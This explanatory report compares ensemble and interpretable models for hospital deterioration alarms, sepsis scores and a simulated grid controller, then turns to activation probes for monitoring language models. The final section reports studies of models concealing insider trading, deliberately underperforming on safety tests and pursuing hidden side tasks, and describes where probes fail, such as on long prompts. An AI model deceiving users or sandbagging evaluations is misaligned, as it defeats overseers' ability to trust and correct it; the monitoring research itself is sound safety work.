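The ensemble is worth as much as an alarm that detects 639 dangerous cases and raises no false alarms. Its advantage over the single model is equivalent to detecting 30 more dangerous cases, whatever the value of *p*, because both models raise the same number of false alarms. But *p* does affect whether either model is worth using. The ensemble raises 5.5 false alarms for each genuine one, so a ward that would tolerate only five per genuine alarm would be better off without it.

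Suppose the designers can lower the single model's threshold until it also detects 900 cases, and its false-alarm rate rises to 5.6%. It then raises 5,544 false alarms, 594 more than the ensemble. If 19 false alarms are as bad as one miss, the extra false alarms are as bad as about 31 misses, so a 0.6-point difference in false-alarm rates can matter as much as a three-point difference in detection. To get a readable model, the ward can accept either 30 extra misses or about 600 extra false alarms, whichever it minds less.

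In a full decision curve analysis, the designers use each value of *p* as the alarm threshold for both models, so that an alarm sounds when the estimated risk is above *p*. They plot net benefit against *p*. If one model's curve is higher over the whole range that staff consider reasonable, nobody has to agree on an exact value. The analysis requires accurate risk estimates, so the designers first have to correct the probabilities from any model trained on balanced samples.

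Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, describe a different measure in a study of short-term loans, where they used an ensemble to improve a short tree:

weighted accuracy = *w* × detection rate + (1 − *w*) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With *w* = 0.5, the ensemble scores 92.5% and the single model 91%. One percentage point of detection is 10 patients here, while one point of false alarms is 990, so under equal weights one detection counts as much as avoiding 99 false alarms. For one detection to count as much as avoiding 19, the designers would have to set *w* to about 0.16. Net benefit is easier to use when danger is rare, because staff can state directly how many false alarms they would accept for one more detection.

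### Computing, delay and upkeep

The amount of computation hardly matters for a forest on a hospital server. A forest of 500 trees, each ten splits deep, makes at most 5,000 comparisons per case, or 500 million for 100,000 cases, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. The amount of computation can matter on a small chip in a car, or when each member of the ensemble is a large neural network.

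Waiting for data can take longer than the calculation. A nurse can take the readings for a points chart at the bedside, while a forest that uses blood tests may have to wait for the laboratory. The ensemble's lead of 30 detections disappears if 30 of its 900 genuine alarms (3.3%) come too late to help. Designers can let the forest run before the blood results arrive, but they should then test how accurate it is without those results.

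Each extra input also adds a chance of error. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of 130-item forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% of five-item forms. Many mistakes would not change the result, and a hospital can avoid most typing by taking data straight from its records. Even then, a laboratory may change its units or a monitor may stop sending readings, and someone has to notice and fix the problem.

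Retraining either model takes little computer time, but people have to check the result. Engineers must repeat the tests and any proofs for a retrained forest. Doctors must reread the single model after it is retrained, or the hospital loses the benefit it chose that model for. The doctors' time may cost more than the engineers'. If the hospital explains its ensemble with a surrogate model, the engineers have to troubleshoot two models, as Rudin points out.

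The price of the software matters as well. Rudin argues that companies profit from keeping models opaque, since few customers would pay for each prediction from a rule they could copy. A list of three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending about as accurately as the proprietary tool COMPAS. A hospital should therefore compare a commercial ensemble with an interpretable model it could train itself. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to state how long their systems are expected to last and what computing resources and maintenance they need, which should make running costs easier to estimate.

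Suppose the ensemble's total cost is $150,000 a year more than the single model's. That is $5,000 for each of the 30 extra detections. If staff respond to 70% of alarms, it is about $7,100 for each extra case they act on. The hospital can ask whether another nurse would help more patients for the same money. At a small hospital with 5,000 cases a year, the ensemble would add only 1.5 detections, each costing $100,000 if the extra cost were still $150,000.

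### Which input decides

The hospital can combine these effects by estimating how many dangerous cases staff will act on with each model:

cases acted on = *a* × [*D* − *q*(1 − *f*)*H*]

Here *a* is the share of genuine alarms that staff act on, and *D* is the number of detections expected from testing. The fault exists with probability *q*, and reviewers find and repair it with probability *f*. If they don't, the fault causes *H* extra misses.

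As a starting point, suppose staff act on 70% of genuine alarms from either model. The fault has a 50% chance of existing and would cause 200 extra misses. Reviewers would find it 30% of the time in the ensemble and 50% of the time in the single model. Then:

ensemble: 0.7 × (900 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 200) = 581

single model: 0.7 × (870 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 200) = 574

The better chance of finding the fault makes up for much of the accuracy gap, but the ensemble still leads by seven cases a year. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. A positive number in the last column means the single model leads.

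| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Single model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra misses by the single model in testing | 30 | 70 to −10 | −35 to +21 |
| Staff response to the single model | 70% | 68% to 74% | −23 to +26 |
| Chance of finding the fault in the single model | 50% | 30% to 80% | −21 to +14 |
| Chance that the fault exists | 50% | 10% to 90% | −18 to +4 |
| Extra misses from the fault | 200 | 50 to 400 | −18 to +7 |
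| Ensemble's genuine alarms that come too late | 0% | 0% to 3% | −7 to +10 |

Any of these inputs could reverse the choice, but the accuracy gap and the staff response rate have the largest effects. The range for the gap is the 95% interval from the earlier test on 200 dangerous cases. If the designers tested both models on 1,000 dangerous cases and found the same rates of disagreement, the interval would shrink to between 12 and 48 extra misses. The single model's lead would then be between −20 and +6, and the response rate would become the most important unknown.

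The ranges are judgements, and giving any input a wider range makes it look more important. Small changes to several inputs can also add up. If staff acted on 72% of the single model's genuine alarms and reviewers had a 60% chance of finding its fault, the single model would lead by about 17 cases.

### A record of the decision

When the result is this close, the people who review the decision later need to know what it depended on. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes documenting the key modelling choices, assumptions and judgements as part of checking a model. A hospital can do this on one page. For the example, assuming a test on 1,000 dangerous cases, the record might read:

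| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn staff that a ward patient may be getting worse; a doctor or nurse decides what to do |
| Models compared | Forest of 500 trees; the best of five readable models on the validation data |
| Test result | At 5% false alarms, 900 and 870 of 1,000 dangerous cases detected; 95% interval for the gap, 12 to 48 |
| Fixed requirement | An alarm always sounds when oxygen saturation is below 85%; a separate rule guarantees this |
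| Untested assumptions | Equal staff response of 70%; a 50% chance of a fault that causes 200 misses; a 20-point better chance of finding it in the readable model |
| Choice | Forest, for an expected seven more cases acted on each year at an extra cost of $150,000 |
| What would reverse it | A response to the readable model one point higher, or a gap of fewer than 20 misses |
| Responsibility | A named doctor and a named engineer; review after 12 months |

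The last three entries matter most if the forest later performs worse than expected. The expected benefit costs about $21,000 per case, and a reviewer who thinks that is too much can challenge the figure.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it reconsider its choice. It should do so after any month with 16 or more misses, or with a false-alarm rate outside 4.5% to 5.5%, which chance alone would rarely produce with about 8,250 safe cases a month. It should also redo the calculation if a trial elsewhere finds a better response to readable alarms, or if a new readable model narrows the gap to fewer than 20 misses. An EU hospital should do the same if the alarm is significantly redesigned after 2 August 2028, because the high-risk requirements would then apply to a previously exempt alarm.

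The supplier may already have some of the necessary data. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that providers of high-risk systems must still keep a plan for monitoring them after sale, and that the European Commission must publish a template by 2 September 2027.

Results on the ward are harder to interpret than test results because the alarm changes what happens to patients. If a nurse responds to a genuine alarm and the patient recovers without getting worse, the records may show a false alarm. The better the staff respond, the less accurate the alarm will seem, and engineers who retrain it on these records could teach it to ignore patients like those it had helped. To guard against this, doctors can review a random sample of alarms each month, using the notes and any treatment that followed to judge whether the patient was in danger when the alarm sounded. They should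 also review some patients who had no alarm, since the hospital may not otherwise learn of dangerous cases that nurses caught but the alarm missed.

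## Hospital wards and power grids

The break-even calculations used an invented hospital where the two models' detection rates differed by three percentage points. Real hospitals usually choose between finished products that also differ in their variables, training data and suppliers, so it is harder to tell what an ensemble contributes.

### Six alarms at seven hospitals

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six early warning scores for ward patients, using 362,926 stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System in the northeastern United States. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on the ward or was moved from it to intensive care. Nurses can calculate three of the scores by hand: MEWS, NEWS and its revision, NEWS2. The other three are commercial products: eCART, the Rothman Index, and the Epic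 Deterioration Index, available in Epic's widely used record software.

eCART had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. NEWS2 reached 0.831, NEWS 0.829, the Rothman Index 0.828, the Epic index 0.808 and MEWS 0.757. A free chart therefore did at least as well as two of the three commercial products.

The researchers also compared the scores at two alarm thresholds. They set each score's lower threshold to detect about as many dangerous readings as a NEWS of 5, and its higher threshold to give about the same false-alarm rate as a NEWS of 7. The table counts stays, so a stay with several alarms counts once.

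| | Stays with an alarm | Deteriorations detected | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, lower threshold | 20.3% | 83.8% | 22 hours |
| NEWS, lower threshold | 31.8% | 84.2% | 31 hours |
| Epic index, lower threshold | 33.5% | 82.0% | 31 hours |
| eCART, higher threshold | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, higher threshold | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Epic index, higher threshold | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |

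At the lower threshold, eCART detected 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but raised an alarm in 41,540 fewer stays. NEWS would be the better choice only for a ward that was willing to accept about 630 more false alarms for each extra detection, or that badly needed the nine extra hours of warning it gave. At the higher threshold, eCART did better on both measures, detecting 1,473 more deteriorations with 4,809 fewer alarms.

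The researchers counted every missed deterioration as a warning of zero hours. At its higher threshold, the Epic index missed 46% of deteriorations, so nearly half the values behind its median warning time were zeros. The median was only one hour mostly because of these misses, rather than late alarms.

eCART came first at all seven hospitals, but the Epic index ranged from 0.856 at one hospital to 0.727 at the one with the oldest patients, where even MEWS did better. Two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, seemed to put the Epic index ahead of NEWS. They defined deterioration differently, and Vanderbilt's definition included calls to the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to a ward in an emergency. Including these calls may have favoured the Epic index if staff could see its score when they decided whether to call.

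### What the Yale comparison can and cannot show

eCART is a boosted ensemble, so its success says little about averaging independent subsamples. It also had better information. It uses 97 variables, including trends, and two of the most heavily weighted (the fastest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours) appear in none of the other five scores. The study can tell a hospital which product would have worked best on these wards, but not how much of the lead came from combining trees.

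The term "artificial intelligence" in the study's title also doesn't distinguish ensembles from simple models. The Hospitalist describes the Epic index as an ordinal logistic regression, which is a weighted sum. Such a formula is readable in principle, but Edelson and colleagues knew of no earlier publication of the index's full error rates at every threshold, and Epic had not published a peer-reviewed account of how the index was developed. When the owner of a simple formula keeps it private, a hospital loses the benefits of a readable model without gaining the accuracy of an ensemble.

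eCART's own history comes closer to a test of the model type, since an older version used logistic regression. On 1.8 million stays at 21 hospitals, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* gives the boosted version an AUROC of 0.834, the older version 0.775 and NEWS 0.766. But the developers added trends and newer training data along with the boosted trees, and they say any of these changes may explain the improvement. In the largest of the three health systems, the older version was even slightly ahead (0.812 to 0.807), although the boosted version led there in later data.

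Two of the Yale study's authors, Edelson and Churpek, had a financial interest in the result. Both declared that they hold patents on eCART and receive royalties, and Edelson also owns part of AgileMD, the company behind it. Churpek helped with the statistical analysis. The other seven authors declared no conflicts. NEWS's lead over the Epic index does not depend on eCART.

A more basic problem is that the Epic and Rothman scores were in use during the study, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards. A high score therefore counted as a false alarm if it led staff to prevent a deterioration, and as a success if it prompted a transfer. The ranking was similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes a large distortion less likely.

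Yale New Haven Health (2024) introduced eCART across its hospitals in January 2024. Deborah Rhodes, the health system's chief quality officer and a co-author of the study, gave the study's findings as the reason and stressed the problems false alarms cause. The health system chose eCART for its accuracy, even though its developers call the model difficult to interpret. Rhodes considered the process for responding to a high score equally important, and the hospitals linked the alarm to set steps for nurses and doctors.

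eCART also required more upkeep from the hospitals than a paper chart does. Its most important variable is the highest breathing rate in the past day, and in the multi-hospital study eCART performed worst in the health system where breathing-rate trends were most often missing. Its live scores were also slightly less accurate than scores calculated afterwards for the same stays (0.817 against 0.825), possibly because staff correct and backdate readings.

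### Three kinds of model on the same records

A study from Taiwan better isolates the effect of model type. In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression on emergency patients at two medical centres. When a patient was admitted to a ward, each model estimated the risk that they would have a cardiac arrest, need a ventilator or move to intensive care within 48 hours. The researchers tested the models on other patients from the same centres and on 54,515 patients at a regional hospital.

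| AUROC | Same two centres | Regional hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| NEWS | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Logistic regression scored 10 to 12 points higher than NEWS, while a forest scored only one or two points higher than logistic regression. Most of the improvement over NEWS therefore came from fitting weights to local data and from extra information, such as blood tests, treatments and a second set of vital signs.

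Even the small gap between the regression and the forest may overstate what averaging adds. All three models started from the same variables, but the regression kept only a subset, while the tree models used them all. The study also gives no detection rates at a shared false-alarm rate, so a hospital cannot tell how many missed cases a one-point gap would mean.

The risk estimates transferred less well to the regional hospital than the rankings did. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. At the regional hospital, the boosted trees scored 0.0154, the forest 0.0158 and the regression 0.0169. Giving every patient the training data's average risk of 2.5% would have scored about 0.0148, better than any of the models. Events were rarer there, at 1.5%. Engineers would have to recalibrate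 any of the three models before staff used its probabilities, so the need for recalibration does not favour either the ensembles or the regression.

*Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression* (Churpek, Yuen and colleagues, 2016), an older American study, compared several models trained on the earlier 60% of records from five hospitals and tested on the later 40%. A random forest was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.80, while logistic regression with straight-line effects reached 0.74. Using smooth curves instead of straight lines raised the regression's AUROC to 0.77, which closed half the gap and still left a readable additive model that a reviewer can plot.

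Neither study had to choose an alarm for use. A hospital with the Taiwanese results could reasonably choose between the forest and the regression based on which is easier to check. Giving up the boosted trees' lead of four or five points would be harder to justify without first trying an additive model.

### A sepsis score in whole numbers

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treating it cause deaths. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2025) turns a logistic regression for predicting sepsis into a points score called STEWS.

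They first summarised each of six vital signs over six periods, using the minimum, median, maximum, mean and standard deviation. This gave 180 candidate variables, plus age and sex. After dropping the uninformative and overlapping ones, they divided each remaining variable except sex into five bands and fitted a regression with a weight for each band. They then divided every weight by the smallest one, rounded to whole numbers, rescaled so that no band counted for more than 5 points either way, and rounded again.

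For example, suppose three bands have weights of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.80. Dividing by 0.10 and rounding gives 1, 2 and 8. Rescaling so that 8 becomes 5 gives 0.6, 1.25 and 5, which round to 1, 1 and 5. The first two bands now get the same number of points, although the second has more than twice the weight of the first.

This loss did no measurable harm when thresholds were set to detect 90% of the hours before sepsis, but the regression was barely better than chance at that setting, so rounding could hardly have made it worse. For both the points score and the regression, 5.1% of alarms were genuine, and a statistical test showed that the two were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. In the test sets, 5% of hours were dangerous by design, so an alarm that sounded every hour would have been right 5% of the time. These figures imply that both models raised false alarms in about 88% of safe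 hours.

The result is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy gap between a good ensemble and a readable model. Kotter and colleagues tested no ensemble, and only 301 patients in their data had sepsis. Two existing charts did significantly better than STEWS. NEWS had 5.3% genuine alarms, and SIRS, a simple older set of criteria, had 6.7%. The researchers also trained a new version of STEWS for each random sample, with its own variables and points, so there is no single chart for a nurse to learn. Readability was the aim of the project, but a hospital choosing among these scores would reject STEWS on accuracy. The conversion method is still useful for a regression that works well, provided the designers retest the rounded score.

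### Effects on deaths and transfers

The Epic index shows that an alarm's accuracy is only loosely connected to its effect on patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) linked the index to rapid response teams in 11 New Jersey hospitals. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate was 23.1% before the change and 18.6% after it. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

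On those figures, the odds of dying fell by 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Other changes in care over the same period could explain some of that 18%. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness and automatic alerts. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, attributed the benefit to the partnership around the algorithm rather than to the algorithm itself.

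*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) describes a stronger test of the same index, comparing patients just above and just below the alarm threshold. These patients should be much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alarm. Among 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, the alarm was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey the extra calls were part of the remedy. Edelson and colleagues note that the study's alarm threshold of 65 would have detected only 30% of deteriorations at Yale, so even an alarm that misses most cases may help the patients it flags.

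Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26% fewer unanticipated deaths on one hospital's general medicine ward after the ward began using the CHARTWatch alarm. This was also a comparison over time, although the researchers looked at wards without the alarm too.

The best evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use an alarm called CONCERN or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the alarm and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. CONCERN uses different information from most ward alarms. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it tracks how often and when nurses check a patient, because nurses watch more closely when something worries them. Its success is a reason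 to look for better variables before trying a more complex model.

*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, finds mixed evidence on whether the scores reduce deaths and, in randomised studies, no clear fall in unplanned intensive-care admissions. All the outcome studies described here compared an alarm and its response with ordinary care or with patients who triggered no alarm. None randomly assigned wards to a more accurate or a more readable alarm, so the response rates in the break-even calculation are still guesses. Where deaths did fall, the response to alarms seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

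### A tree and a forest running a simulated grid

In Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, the readable model lost almost no performance. The models in this study control a power grid instead of raising alarms. When a line carries too much power, an operator can sometimes relieve it by switching equipment between connection points in a substation, which reroutes the power without cutting anyone off.

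The researchers used a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions. They trained a neural network by trial and error, recorded its choices whenever a line exceeded 85% of its limit, and then trained a decision tree and a random forest to imitate those choices. The tree had 199 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, and the forest's 100 trees had 190,628.

All the controllers then ran the grid through 100 new episodes of up to three weeks. In this closed-loop operation, each action affected the conditions the controller faced next, so a small mistake could lead to a situation that the training data never covered.

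| | Nodes | Same choice as the neural network | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 59 |
| Neural network | – | – | 37 |
| No action | – | – | 3 |

The tree and the forest kept the grid running for almost exactly the same total time, 472,802 and 472,804 five-minute steps. Averaging probably had little to improve, because the task was simple. One leaf of the tree covered 89.6% of the training cases and always output the same reconfiguration of one substation.

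The forest imitated the network less well than the single tree did, but this does not show that single trees imitate better in general. The researchers recorded three random draws from the network's preferences in each situation, so identical readings could have different labels. They limited the single tree to 100 leaves, which probably kept it to the most common choices. The forest's trees averaged 954 leaves and could fit more of the noise in the labels. A forest of equally small trees would have been a fairer comparison.

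The totals also do not show a safety problem. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure, but a real operator would have lost safety margin. Dmitruka and Freivalds plotted line loads for only three of the 100 episodes, so it is unclear how common such overloads were. In another of the three, every controller failed at about the same time.

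The tree and the forest performed equally well, but Dmitruka and Freivalds prefer the tree for operators because engineers can read and check its rules. They conclude that the forest's complexity is not justified. Both took about three milliseconds of computing time per step. They call the tree a candidate, not a system certified as safe, and would add filters that block dangerous actions, checks on what would happen if a line failed, a way to detect unfamiliar situations, and a cautious fallback.

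These safeguards matter because the tree relies mainly on how the substations are connected, while the neural network relied mainly on line loads. The same connections can be safe at low demand and dangerous at high demand. An engineer who reads all 100 leaves knows which action the tree takes in every situation, but not how much power will flow through each line afterward. That depends on the physics of the grid, so someone still has to simulate each action before carrying it out.

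## Monitoring language models

The inputs to a hospital alarm or a grid controller have names, such as breathing rate or line load, so an engineer who reads the rule knows what it depends on. Companies also need alarms for language models, to catch a model that deceives its user or a user who wants help with a crime. Such an alarm can read the conversation or the model's activations, which are unnamed numbers that the model computes internally. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. It is often only a weighted sum, but a person can learn almost nothing from its weights about what it detects.

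### How to train a probe

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose lists have between 2,048 and 8,192 numbers. A linear probe is a linear model whose variables are the numbers in one of these lists.

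Training the probe means finding weights that give dangerous examples higher scores than safe ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe in four steps:

1. Take 306 true facts, one of which is about the reclassification of Pluto.
2. Insert each fact twice as the model's answer, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. Cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.
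3. Record the activations for the remaining words of the fact at one layer. These words are the same in both versions, so any difference must come from the instruction.
4. Fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets of activations.

A simpler method skips the regression and uses the average "deceptive" activations minus the average "honest" ones as the weights.

The probe can score a new answer by scoring every token and averaging the results. Operators set the alarm threshold using scores from harmless conversations. If they have 1,000 such conversations and accept false alarms on 1%, they set the threshold near the tenth-highest score.

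According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a probe needs only tens to hundreds of labelled examples, which are almost always synthetic. Running a probe also takes little compute, because the language model has already produced the activations while writing its answer.

### A simple rule with nameless inputs

Linear models normally count as readable in the weaker sense, in which a person can understand each part. For example, a doctor can object to the weight on blood pressure. People can't check the weights this way when the inputs are a language model's activations, because nobody knows what activation number 2,817 measures.

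The probe's individual weights have no fixed meaning. Suppose a token has only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's weights are 2 and 0, so the score is 6. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the activations to 2.83 and −1.41 and the weights to 1.41 and −1.41. The score is still 6, but the second activation, which seemed irrelevant before the rotation, now seems to matter as much as the first.

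Reviewers can still look at which texts score high. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for a standard deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer by a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. They suspect the probe had partly learned to detect answers that don't suit the role the model is playing. This kind of review is more like testing a forest than reading a points chart, because it can only reveal faults on texts that someone thinks to try.

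### What single probes detect

The best-known result on deception comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The false alarm rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception, which are probably easier to recognise as honest than honest answers in situations that tempt the model to deceive. The paper describes the performance as insufficient for a robust defence.

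Natarajan and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained a probe on simple facts, with the same standard instructions, using a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The probe's mean AUROC on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers was 0.689, and on one set it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained directly on examples from each set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the probe trained on simple facts often did not use it.

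In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained activation probes on synthetic conversations to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They tested the probes on six outside data sets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor, but the probe needed only about a millionth of the computation.

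Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, a far higher share than most services would see. If only 100 in 10,000 were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and checking uncertain cases with a monitor that uses more compute. They also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it. With more examples, the probe outperformed every language model they had only prompted to do the task.

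*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed probes now in use. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained only on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much, and tested the probes on both.

| | Linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
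|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, short prompts | 86.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Attacks detected, long prompts | 0.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and it failed almost completely on long ones. The windowed probe takes the highest score of any ten neighbouring tokens. It detected more, but its rule is no longer simple because it first passes the activations through a small neural network. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. The last row of the table shows that a false-alarm rate is of little use unless operators know which harmless prompts it was measured on. Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted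 a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds.

Whether a probe beats a language model that reads the text depends partly on how much effort went into the language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes beat much larger language models, but those models had no training for the task and nobody had refined their instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their best probes slightly outperformed the strongest monitors that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning (98.7% versus 97.7% AUROC in one test setting).

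### Averaging probes trained on different data

The plain subsampled ensemble, which averages probes trained on random subsets of the same examples, has hardly been tried on activations. No published study seems to compare it with a single probe.

Some researchers have come close to testing an ensemble of subsampled probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained five probes on random 85% subsamples for every combination of model, task and layer, but scored each probe separately. Bajwa and Poesio averaged three copies of a more complex probe that differed only in their random starting values, and did not report how much the averaging helped. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 different starting values and kept the copy that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the linear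 probe with the best design lowered it by more than 13 times as much.

Theory does not settle the question either. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is usually stable, which suggests a small gain from averaging. But a probe often has more inputs than training examples. Duan's subsamples held at most 595 examples, while the larger of the two models has 3,584 activations per token. Many different sets of weights can then fit the training data perfectly, and averaging might cancel some of the accidental differences between them.

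Testing an ensemble of linear probes directly would take little compute. Researchers could train 100 probes on random halves of the data, average their raw scores, and compare detection at a 1% false-alarm rate with that of one probe trained on all the data. The average of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so the ensemble would need no more compute to run than a single probe and would be just as interpretable. Averaging could not correct a fault in the synthetic examples, because all 100 probes would learn from them.

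### Averaging probes from different layers

There is more evidence on combining layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained statements that the model had reason to believe were false. They then tested the probes on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent was also told to pursue a hidden side task.

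After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They recorded the probe's score with "No" filled in as the answer, then with "Yes", and used the difference. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

They compared four designs, all of which read the same six layers:

- The linear ensemble trains one linear probe per layer and averages the six probabilities.
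- The second ensemble does the same with small neural networks.
- A covariance probe joins the six layers together and also measures how the activations vary across tokens.
- An axial probe is a small language-model-like network that relates every layer and every token to the others.

On the larger models other than Kimi K3, all four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble reached 0.89, the ensemble of small networks 0.94, and both joint probes 0.98. For that model, the axial probe has 8.1 million weights and the linear ensemble has 43,000.

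The two ensembles read the same layers and the same single token, so the first five points of the gap on Kimi K3 come from letting each member be nonlinear. The other four could come from reading the layers jointly or reading more tokens, since the joint probes do both. The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation.

One complex probe looks safer than an average of simple probes, because nobody could have predicted that Kimi K3 would be the exception. But the comparison does not include the best single layer, so it does not show how much averaging six linear probes improves on using one. The average is also not a single linear rule, because it combines probabilities instead of raw scores.

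### Combining probes for different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions used in training. They contrasted honesty with one of 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, instead of using the standard probe's contrast between "honest" and "deceptive".

| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten data sets |
|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 |
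| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each data set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row is an upper limit and partly reflects luck, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its result. But some of the advantage is real, since the best probe on one half of a data set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

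Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes, but did not test a combination. It would differ from a subsampled ensemble, whose members all perform the same task. Averaging the probes' scores could hide a warning from the one probe that detects a rare kind of deception. Flagging an answer when any probe fires would preserve that warning but increase false alarms. If 16 probes each had a 1% false-alarm rate and erred independently, about 15% of honest answers would set off at least one. To guarantee an overall rate of no more than 1%, operators would have to set each probe's rate to about 0.06%, and a test set of 10,000 honest answers would produce only about six false alarms per probe from which to estimate that rate.

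Many of the specialised probes were also near-copies of one another. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85 across the test answers. A combination of probes could leave out most of these with little loss.

The study's results also suggest that ensembles over training data or layers would help little. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in AUROC, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.3-70B. An ensemble that varies only the facts or the layer averages over choices that made little difference here, and all its members would share the weaknesses of one set of instructions. However, AUROC measures overall performance, and two probes with the same AUROC can still make different mistakes, so such an ensemble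 might still help.

### Classifiers built on named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to give a probe's inputs names. It is a small network that rewrites a token's activations **x** as a list of features **f** and then tries to rebuild the original from the list:

**f** = max(0, *W***x** + **c**), **x** ≈ *V***f** + **d**

The list may have tens of thousands of entries, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any one token. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, given by a column of *V*. People or other language models label each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active.

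A classifier can then add up a few labelled features instead of thousands of unlabelled numbers. If a deception classifier gave weight to a feature labelled "fiction", a reviewer could see the problem and delete that term, as the doctors did with asthma. The label is only a summary of examples, so the reviewer should also check what else activates the feature.

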